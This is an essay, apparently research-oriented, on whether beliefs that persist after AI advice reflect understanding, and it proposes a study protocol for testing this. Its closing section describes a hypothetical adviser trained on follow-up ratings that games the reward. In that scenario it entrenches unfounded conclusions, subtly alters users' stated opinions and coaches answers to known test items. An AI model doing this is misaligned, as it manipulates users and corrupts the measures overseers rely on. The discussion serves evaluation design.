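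The experiment measured beliefs in a single session, so it doesn't show that they would have lasted for weeks. The same group of researchers had earlier found a similar effect on people's beliefs about themselves. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) describes experiments in which students received false feedback on how well they could tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The feedback still affected how they rated their ability after they learned that the researchers had fixed it in advance. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* reports a study with a longer follow-up, in which researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe this after first denying it, and the researchers looked for effects on their behaviour up to four months later.

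### Defending an answer one never gave

People in the firefighter experiments started with at least some weak evidence. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments that changed people's views without giving them any. Participants, 140 in one experiment and 232 in another, marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements about Swedish politics, such as a proposal to put the state in charge of schools. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the software had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale.

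All participants read the four answers aloud, and half also explained their reasons. They could change any answer that looked wrong, and corrected about half of the altered ones. They accepted the others as their own, and many defended a position they had rejected minutes earlier. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes and about a week later.

The table shows how far people had moved, on a 100-point scale, towards the altered answers they had accepted. The figures come from a statistical model that Strandberg and colleagues fitted to both experiments.

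| Group | A few minutes later | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read the answer aloud | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Read it aloud and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer. For answers that the software had not changed, the figures were 12% and 17%. Nobody had given participants an argument for their new position; they had only been led to believe, falsely, that they already held it.

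The experiments provide weaker evidence that explaining an answer strengthens the change. The table covers only the altered answers that people accepted, and participants who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the altered ones. The altered answers they accepted may therefore have been on issues where their opinions were weak. Across all altered answers, including corrected ones, explaining made no significant difference. The time people spent explaining an accepted answer ranged from about half a minute to four minutes and had no detectable link to how far their opinions moved.

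The comparison between altered and unaltered answers is more reliable, because the altered answers were chosen at random. By this measure, 36% of the immediate effect remained after a week in the first experiment and 60% in the second. For political conversations with AI, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, so changes without any grounds may fade somewhat faster. That would give some support to Lyu and colleagues' reading, but the studies differ too much for this comparison to be strong evidence.

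An AI adviser could accidentally change a user's opinion in the way this software did deliberately. If it sums up her opinion slightly wrongly and asks her to say more about why she holds it, she may supply good reasons and keep the new opinion for weeks. Strandberg and colleagues didn't test this, but their participants had a much better chance of noticing a changed answer, since they had marked the originals only minutes before.

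### What it takes to understand why

The philosopher Alison Hills offers a more exact account of what these people lacked. She developed it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and other work, and Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, summarises it. To understand why a moral claim is true, a person has to grasp the reasons for it, and grasping them consists of several abilities. Take the claim that the manager was wrong to promote his relative, and the reason that he passed over a better candidate. A person who understands this believes the claim, believes that this is the reason for it, and is able to:

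- follow someone else's explanation of why the promotion was wrong
- explain it in her own words
- conclude that the promotion was wrong, or probably wrong, when she hears that he passed over a better candidate
- draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example about a teacher who gave her son the lead in the school play over a better actor
- give the right reason when she hears only that the promotion was wrong
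- give the right reason in the similar case when she hears only that the teacher was wrong

Asking someone to rate the manager again doesn't directly test any of these abilities. Hills compares them to practical skills such as swimming, which people rarely learn just by listening to instructions. Even if an AI explains favouritism perfectly, the user may be left with a correct opinion that she can't apply to the school play.

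Her list doesn't include the ability to answer objections. That ability matters after conversations with a persuasive AI, because an AI that argues for one side can give people all six abilities without showing them how strong the other side's case is. Someone may explain clearly why favouritism is wrong and still not know how to answer a manager who argues that he can trust his relative and couldn't trust a stranger.

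On Hills's account, a person can understand why a claim is true only if it is true. At least one of the two groups of firefighter students therefore had many of these abilities without understanding anything about success in firefighting. On moral questions, researchers can test whether a participant explains her view well and applies it consistently, but they can't say that she understands why it is true unless they also know that it is true.

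Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, considers Hills's account too narrow. In her view, moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and an account built around explanations leaves out the importance of personal experience. A woman who once lost a job to the boss's nephew might recognise forms of favouritism that others miss, yet be bad at explaining what is wrong with favouritism. A written test would underrate her and overrate someone who has learned to repeat a chatbot's arguments fluently. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out that most recent work still shares Hills's assumption that moral understanding means understanding why something is so.

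### When taking someone's word is reasonable

Hills contrasts understanding with pure moral testimony, in which one person tells another that something is right or wrong without giving reasons. Most people would take a friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odder to ask her whether eating meat is wrong and simply adopt her answer. Yet if she is right and the person asking trusts her, that person seems to gain knowledge, so it is puzzling that anyone would object.

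Hills argues that people who rely on testimony, even when they gain knowledge, are less able to judge new cases and can't act for the reasons that make an action right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. For Hills, an action like this lacks moral worth.

Julia Markovits disagrees and compares moral advice with medical advice. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommended it has a good reason for taking it, even though she doesn't know how it works. Hills replies that the doctor has expertise the patient lacks, and that the moral adviser likewise has something the person following the advice lacks.

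A different worry, which Hills attributes to Robert Howell, is that a moral belief taken on trust may remain isolated from a person's other beliefs, feelings and motives. Such isolation might be why the moral judgements that lasted in the experiment by Teng and colleagues did not carry over to punishment. But Hills notes that beliefs taken on trust can fit well with what a person already thinks, and can be a first step towards a more coherent view.

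Even on Hills's account, deferring is sometimes the best choice. She discusses an example from Karen Jones about Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising its less obvious forms. When the women around him call someone sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. If he insisted on working it out for himself, he would be wrong more often. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, argues that even if testimony provides only knowledge, this doesn't show that people would understand more if they ignored a reliable adviser.

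AI advisers usually give reasons, so their advice is rarely pure testimony. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can lead to understanding when the listener cooperates with the speaker rather than simply deferring. Users could therefore come away from the same advice with or without understanding. For example, someone who asks a chatbot whether a manager was wrong to promote an employee might also ask whether the promotion would still be wrong if nobody better had applied, and use the answer to work out what matters. Another user might skip the reasons and read only the chatbot's conclusion.

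Deference is reasonable only if the adviser is reliable about the question at hand. Hills notes that the adviser needs relevant experience and good judgement on that question, but doesn't have to be a moral expert who is right about everything. The user also needs some reason, beyond the quality of the adviser's writing, to think it is reliable. In most of the persuasion experiments, the AI argued for whichever side the researchers had chosen, so its verdict was not evidence of the truth. In the 2024 conspiracy study, by contrast, nearly all the AI's claims were accurate, and someone who deferred to it ended up with a better-supported belief.

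Reliable advisers are harder to find on disputed questions. Hills reports that Sliwa thinks this partly explains why it seems odd to take someone's word on a moral question. If informed people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, a listener has little basis for deciding whom to believe, and this is true of any controversial question, moral or not. A user may have good evidence that a chatbot is accurate about the costs of a housing policy, but that is weak evidence that it weighs the interests of tenants and owners correctly.

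### Forgetting the reasons

People also hold many beliefs without remembering why, and most of these beliefs seem reasonable. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Sally reads in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for health. A year later she still believes it, and her belief still seems justified, although she has forgotten where she learned it and what the evidence was. Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence, because it challenges theories on which a belief is justified only by what the person has in mind now.

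Defenders of such theories reply that Sally still has some support. She seems to remember the fact clearly, she feels confident, and she knows that her memory is generally good. Goldman argues that if she had read it in a disreputable tabloid and forgotten that too, she would have the same clear memory and confidence, but her belief would not seem justified. If he is right, how she formed the belief still matters after she has forgotten it. Some philosophers disagree because they think two people in the same state of mind are equally justified.

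In *Change in View*, Gilbert Harman notes that people can't keep a record of their reasons for everything they believe, so he thinks it is reasonable for them to keep a belief until they have positive grounds to think it was badly founded. He uses experiments like those with the firefighters to argue that people often fail to keep track of how their beliefs depend on particular evidence. On his view, someone who keeps a belief after the evidence for it is discredited needn't be stubborn if she doesn't realise that she had no other evidence. His rule doesn't justify keeping the belief once she does realise this.

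The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Memory* also lists a problem of forgotten defeat, in which people have forgotten a reason against their belief. The sleeper effect could produce such cases, since someone may remember an argument but forget why she distrusted it.

These arguments affect what researchers can conclude from a late follow-up. Suppose a participant can't say, ten months after a conversation, why she changed her mind about immigration. She may have taken the AI's word for it, or she may have weighed the arguments carefully and then forgotten them, as Sally did. She fails a test of understanding in both cases, but only in the second case did she have good reasons of her own when she changed her mind. Her memory of the arguments does little to show which case is hers. The psychologist Abelson (1986) calls the link between remembering arguments and accepting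 their conclusion weak and erratic at best.

Even when a belief is justified, someone who has forgotten the reasons for it can no longer tell when to give it up. If the newspaper withdraws its story about broccoli, Sally won't know that her belief was based on it. Similarly, someone who remembers only that the manager was wrong won't see why it matters when she learns that his relative was the only applicant.

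### Four combinations

A faded conclusion is also not reliable evidence that the person never understood the argument, because they may have understood it and later forgotten it or found a flaw in it.

Taking the manager's promotion of his relative as an example, a change of view can turn out in four ways:

| | Still holds the new view a month later | Has gone back to the old view |
|---|---|---|
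| Understood the grounds | She sees that no better candidate applied, which makes the promotion less serious, and judges a similar case at her own firm the same way | She followed this argument but has forgotten it, or she has realised that better candidates may not apply if they expect the relative to win |
| Accepted the conclusion | She remembers that the chatbot thought it wasn't serious, and nobody has disagreed with her since | She took the chatbot's word for it, but then a friend who seemed just as knowledgeable disagreed |

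A follow-up rating shows whether someone kept a conclusion, not how well they understand it. Researchers can't infer understanding from the rating, because the better-reasoned view isn't always the one that lasts. A woman who drops her conclusion after finding a new objection understands the issue better than one who still agrees with the chatbot because nobody has contradicted her. If an AI company judged its advice by whether conclusions last, it would count the first woman as a failure and the second as a success.

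### How much persistence should change the estimate

Persistence can still be some evidence of understanding if understood conclusions last more often than accepted ones. Bayes' theorem gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose that half of the people who changed their minds understood the grounds and the other half merely accepted the conclusion. Suppose also that understood conclusions last 70% of the time and accepted ones 50%. These numbers are invented. The chance that someone with a lasting conclusion understood it is:

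(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.60 = 58%

For someone whose conclusion faded, the chance is:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 37.5%, or about 38%

A researcher who started at 50% should therefore move up by only 8 points if the conclusion lasts, and down by about 12 if it fades. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Chance of understanding beforehand | Understood conclusions that last | Accepted conclusions that last | Chance of understanding if it lasted | Chance of understanding if it faded |
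|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| 20% | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| 50% | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 42% | 63% |

The argument for internalisation depends on the third row. Persistence is strong evidence of understanding only if conclusions accepted without being understood rarely last, and the experiments with firefighters and altered answers give reason to doubt that. In the last row, persistence is evidence against understanding. That could happen if the AI's verdict was easier to remember than its argument, or if everyone around the person agreed with the verdict.

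A lasting answer is much stronger evidence against polite agreement than it is for understanding. Suppose that equal numbers of people understood the grounds for a conclusion, accepted it without understanding them, and only pretended to agree, and that their new answers last 70%, 50% and 10% of the time. Among those whose answers last, 54% understood, 38% accepted and 8% pretended. The share who pretended has fallen from a third, but people who understood outnumber those who only accepted by just 1.4 to 1.

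Repeating the same kind of follow-up adds less evidence of understanding than independent follow-ups would. If they were independent, two lasting answers in the first example would raise the chance of understanding from 50% to 66%, and three would raise it to 73%. But someone who still holds a view after a month because all her friends share it will probably hold it after two months for the same reason. The second rating would then confirm that her view is stable without adding evidence about why she holds it.

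## How to test a conclusion without the adviser

Participants in these studies never had to defend most of the views that lasted. A better test would have people work through the question again, but the way researchers ask them can change their answers.

### Views that stand up to a challenge

Psychologists distinguish persistence, how well a view lasts even if nobody challenges it, from resistance, how well it survives opposing arguments. The two often go together. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) gave a message about a new consumer product to people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't. It persuaded both groups equally, but over the next two days the views of those who enjoy thinking faded less. *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes* (Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues, 2013) describes this experiment and also cites it for the broader claim that the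 attitudes of people who enjoy thinking are harder to change.

Their own experiment, with 76 students in Madrid, found a similar difference in persistence. Some students read seven strong arguments in favour of South American immigrants, and others read about swipe cards at the university. The first group was about a point more favourable to immigrants on a nine-point scale, regardless of how much they enjoyed thinking. Two days later, the arguments still had a significant effect on the students who enjoyed thinking more, but not on the others. Judging by the published statistics, this later analysis included only about 59 students. Nobody argued against the new attitudes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ones that lasted were also more resistant to counterarguments.

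Wegener, Clark and Petty (2006) did find a difference in resistance to change. As Cárdaba and colleagues describe the study, participants relied on stereotypes when they judged individuals. Their judgements were equally extreme whether or not they had thought carefully, but the ones they had thought about were harder to change. This supports the idea that two people can give the same rating and hold it with different firmness. The firmer judgements were still stereotypes, so resistance to change doesn't show that a judgement is well founded.

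Resistance can also depend on which side a person hears first. Chong and Druckman, in *Counter-Framing Effects*, studied how people respond over time to competing presentations of a political issue. Under some conditions, people motivated to form strong opinions from the first presentation tended to defend them against the later one. Someone who spends an hour hearing one side from an AI adviser may do the same when she hears the other side a month later. She may reject an objection because it is weak or because she has already made up her mind.

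Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some participants a strong objection and others a weak one. People who understand the reasons for their view should change it more in response to the strong objection, while people who are merely committed to it will resist both. Those with few reasons of their own may be swayed by either. In *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory*, Wood (1982) counted the beliefs and past experiences that people could recall about an issue, and similarly expected those who recalled few to move further towards a message that opposed their view.

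### Why thinking alone is not a neutral check

Asking people to sit quietly and think the question through again could distort the test, because thinking alone can make an existing attitude more extreme. In a study summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Abraham Tesser and his colleagues told students about fictitious strangers with likeable or unlikeable traits. Some students then spent a few minutes just thinking about the strangers. They came to like the likeable ones more and the unlikeable ones less, although they had learned nothing new. Tesser and Conlee (1975) found that attitudes were more likely to become extreme the longer people thought.

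The traditional explanation of the mere thought effect is that people with more time produce more thoughts that agree with their existing attitude. *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) explores a further explanation, that the effect may also depend on how people regard their thoughts, as well as how many they have.

Asking people to think again on their own can inflate the AI's measured effect, because the adviser may have changed which side they start from. Suppose two groups rate their support for charging drivers to enter a city centre at 45 out of 100. One group discusses the charge with an AI and rises to 60, while the other stays at 45. A month later neither has moved, and the researchers ask everyone to think about the charge alone for ten minutes. If thinking pushes each group 5 points further from the midpoint of 50, the AI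 group rises to 65 and the control group falls to 40. The AI's measured effect grows from 15 points to 25, even though nobody has found a better argument.

Although a control group usually removes influences unrelated to the treatment, it can't remove the effect of ten minutes of thought here, because the same ten minutes push the two groups in opposite directions.

Asking people for their reasons may work better than just asking them to think. Min (2005), in *Message-induced polarization and depolarization through the emotional, authoritarian, and rational justification*, compared the two on the topics of alcohol and food. Just thinking made attitudes slightly more extreme, while analysing the reasons for an attitude made it slightly less extreme.

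Giving reasons can also change people's ratings. If explaining themselves moved both groups in the example 5 points towards the midpoint, they would end at 55 and 50, and the AI's effect would appear to have shrunk to 5 points. Researchers therefore need to record a rating before they ask people to think about their answer. Afterwards, they should pay more attention to what people can do with their reasons than to how far the rating moves.

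### A protocol for unassisted reconsideration

A brief search of papers published since June 2025 found no study in which people worked through a question again, without AI, after settling it with an AI's help, though one may exist. Corbett and Tangen asked participants at the start to explain why they believed a psychological misconception, but both follow-ups only repeated the original ratings. Asking for another explanation two months later would have come closer to such a test, by showing whether people could now explain why the misconception was wrong. In the news experiment by Rani and colleagues, participants judged new headlines alone but didn't reconsider an earlier conclusion.

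A study of the city-centre charge could randomly assign people to three groups. The first discusses the charge with an AI adviser instructed to help them consider both sides. The second spends the same time with the same information but no AI. Each person in this group could read the facts and arguments from the conversation of someone in the first group who began with a similar view. The third group spends the time on an unrelated subject.

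The researchers contact everyone again after one, three and twelve months. All participants rate the charge each time, but each takes the full test only once, at a randomly chosen follow-up, because explaining their reasons at one month might itself make their views last until three months.

The full test has five steps:

1. Rate the charge again, without a request to think about it.
2. Give the reasons for and against it from memory.
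3. Judge a similar proposal in a new setting.
4. Reply to the strongest objection.
5. Respond to the news that one of the facts behind the conclusion was false.

This order keeps later steps from affecting earlier ones. For example, hearing an objection first would remind participants of arguments they should try to recall on their own, and learning that a fact is false would change the evidence they are reasoning from. At the end, participants rate the charge again.

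Take a woman who came to support the charge because the AI told her that most poorer commuters in the city travel by bus, and that fewer cars would make the buses faster. This is how she might respond:

| Step | If she understood the grounds | If she merely accepted the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rates the charge again | Still supports it, or has found a reason not to | Still supports it, or has drifted back |
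| Gives reasons from memory | Explains that poorer commuters would gain from faster buses | Recalls that the AI thought the charge was fair |
| Judges a charge in a town without buses | Supports it less, because poorer workers there have to drive | Supports it just as much |
| Hears that night cleaners have to drive because no buses run then | Suggests exempting the night hours, or supports the charge less | Repeats her conclusion, or drops it without saying why |
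| Learns that most poorer commuters in the city actually drive | Supports the charge less, or explains what other reasons she has | Doesn't change her rating, or can't explain the change |

The last step resembles the firefighter experiment by Anderson and colleagues, in which beliefs persisted after participants learned that all the evidence was invented. This step needs a comparison, because people may lower their ratings after any correction. So half the participants could learn that a minor detail was false, such as the year the city first discussed the charge. Someone who understands the argument should react to the news about poorer commuters and largely ignore the news about the year. Someone who reacts equally to both may just have lost trust in the adviser. To avoid misleading people about a real policy, the researchers could use a fictional city and tell participants that its facts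 may change.

Raters should score the answers without knowing which group a participant was in, and apply the same standard to supporters and opponents of the charge. They should also note whether each reason concerns the charge or the adviser. Chaiken (1980) found evidence that changes of opinion last longer when they come from the content of a message than from its source. A participant who gives three reasons, all about how knowledgeable the AI was, shows much less understanding than one who gives a single reason about buses.

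The group that never deliberated matters as much for the later steps as for the ratings. Many people could work out on the spot that a charge is harder on poorer workers in a town without buses. If 50% of this group and 52% of the AI group pass that step, passing it shows little about what people took from the conversation.

Comparing the AI group with the readers shows what the AI added to the information. Suppose equal shares of both groups keep their new view for three months, but the AI group does worse on the new setting and the false fact. Then the AI probably led more people to rely on its verdict. If the AI group does better, the conversation taught them something that reading did not, even though the ratings showed no difference.

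Such a study would be large but feasible. It would need about 385 people in each group at each follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 50% and 60%. With three groups and three follow-ups, that is almost 3,500 full tests. If 69% of participants returned, as in the attitude studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the researchers would have to recruit about 5,000 people.

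### How much a pass should count

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a conclusion that lasted raised the chance that a person had understood its grounds from 50% to 58%. Expressed as odds, this is 0.35 to 0.25, or 1.4 to 1. Suppose that 60% of people who understood the grounds pass the test with the new setting, compared with 20% of those who merely accepted the conclusion. Passing is three times as common among those who understood, so a pass multiplies the odds by three:

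1.4 × 3 = 4.2

4.2 ÷ (4.2 + 1) = 81%

A fail halves the odds, because 40% of those who understood fail and 80% of the others do. If these rates are the same whether or not people kept their view, the chances of understanding are:

| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion lasted | 81% | 41% |
| Conclusion faded | 64% | 23% |

Someone who passes the test but no longer holds the conclusion is more likely to have understood it than someone who still holds it but fails. A researcher who had only the ratings would rank the second person higher.

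Passing a second test of the same strength would raise the 81% to 93%, but only if the two tests were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who is quick at reasoning will tend to do well on both, whatever she learned from the AI. If the same people always passed both, a second pass would leave the figure at 81%.

Researchers would also need to check whether the real pass rates are close to 60% and 20%. They could teach one group the argument until they could explain it, and tell another group only the conclusion and that a reliable expert endorses it. Comparing the two groups' pass rates on each step would show how well that step distinguishes people who understand the argument from people who only accept the conclusion. Even a step that looked demanding would be useless for this purpose if both groups passed it equally often.

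### Forgetting, fluency and everyday AI use

A test from memory puts complicated arguments at a disadvantage because they are harder to recall than slogans. A sound case for the charge might depend on traffic counts, bus timetables and the effect on shops, and a person who weighed all of this carefully could remember little of it a year later.

One solution is to let participants write a page of notes in their own words after deliberating, and to give the notes back to them once they have tried to answer from memory. People who understood the argument but forgot it should then do much better. The new setting and the false fact become the most useful steps, because the notes don't contain the answers to them. Writing notes may itself make a view last longer, as writing arguments did for students in Watts's experiment, so only a random half of each group should write them.

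The researchers could also give a small random sample the full test a day after the conversation. Comparing this sample with people tested later would show how much of the failure rate comes from forgetting and how much was there from the start. A day's wait would be better than testing people immediately, when they may be tired or still dependent on the AI, as Rani and colleagues suspect their participants were.

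Articulate people will pass more easily, and a woman who knows from experience how the charge would affect her may struggle to explain it. Random assignment spreads articulate people evenly across the groups, so this is mainly a problem for conclusions about individuals. To reduce it, researchers could have everyone explain their view on an unrelated issue beforehand and adjust for how well they do. They could also give more weight to changes in ratings, since someone can rate a charge lower for a town with no buses without having to write anything.

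People may also try less hard once the adviser is gone. Liu and colleagues found that people who had just lost access to an AI skipped more questions, in both reading and mathematics. A blank answer may therefore mean that someone didn't try. Researchers should count blanks separately from poor answers and pay participants for careful answers, whichever side they take.

Everyday use of AI makes it harder to keep the test unassisted. During the test, researchers can block pasting, or have some participants answer aloud on a video call and check whether their results differ from the others'. But over twelve months, people in every group may ask a chatbot about the charge. If a fifth of those who never deliberated asked one, and gained as much as the AI group had, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth.

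Researchers can't reasonably forbid participants from discussing the charge with an AI for a year. They can ask at each follow-up whether participants have done so, but shouldn't simply exclude those who have, because the conversation in the study may have prompted some of them to do it. Using a fictional city helps too, since a chatbot at home can explain the general arguments for such charges but has no information about how this city's poorer residents travel. Outside conversations would also affect the one-month results less than the later ones.

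### An adviser trained to make conclusions last

A company could train its AI adviser on follow-up ratings, rewarding it when users still agree with a conclusion months later instead of when they first agree. But the adviser could earn that reward by making unfounded conclusions last. It might learn to repeat its verdict in a memorable phrase, persuade users to announce their new view to friends, or bring the subject up again just before the follow-up. It might also slip small changes into its summaries of users' opinions, like the software in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues.

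In the earlier example, 70% of understood conclusions and 50% of accepted ones lasted, so with equal numbers of each, 60% of all conclusions lasted. Suppose training raises the rate for accepted conclusions to 80% and changes nothing else. Then 75% of all conclusions last, and the company reports an improvement. But the number of users who understand the grounds hasn't changed, and the chance that someone with a lasting conclusion understands it has dropped from 58% to 47%.

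Rewarding the adviser for good results on the full test would be safer, because users would have to do more than agree. It could still fail if the adviser had the questions in advance. For example, if they included the objection about the night cleaners, the adviser could teach every user to suggest an exemption for night hours, and users would pass that step without being able to answer any other objection. People outside the company, ideally including opponents of the conclusion, should therefore supply the new settings and objections and change them for each test.

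Even an adviser that can't predict the questions could teach users to argue well for whichever side it favours. To check for this, researchers could randomly assign similar people to two versions of the adviser that favour opposite conclusions about the charge. If both groups kept their views and scored equally well on every step, the test would show that people had learned to reason from what they were told, but it wouldn't show which version gave better advice.
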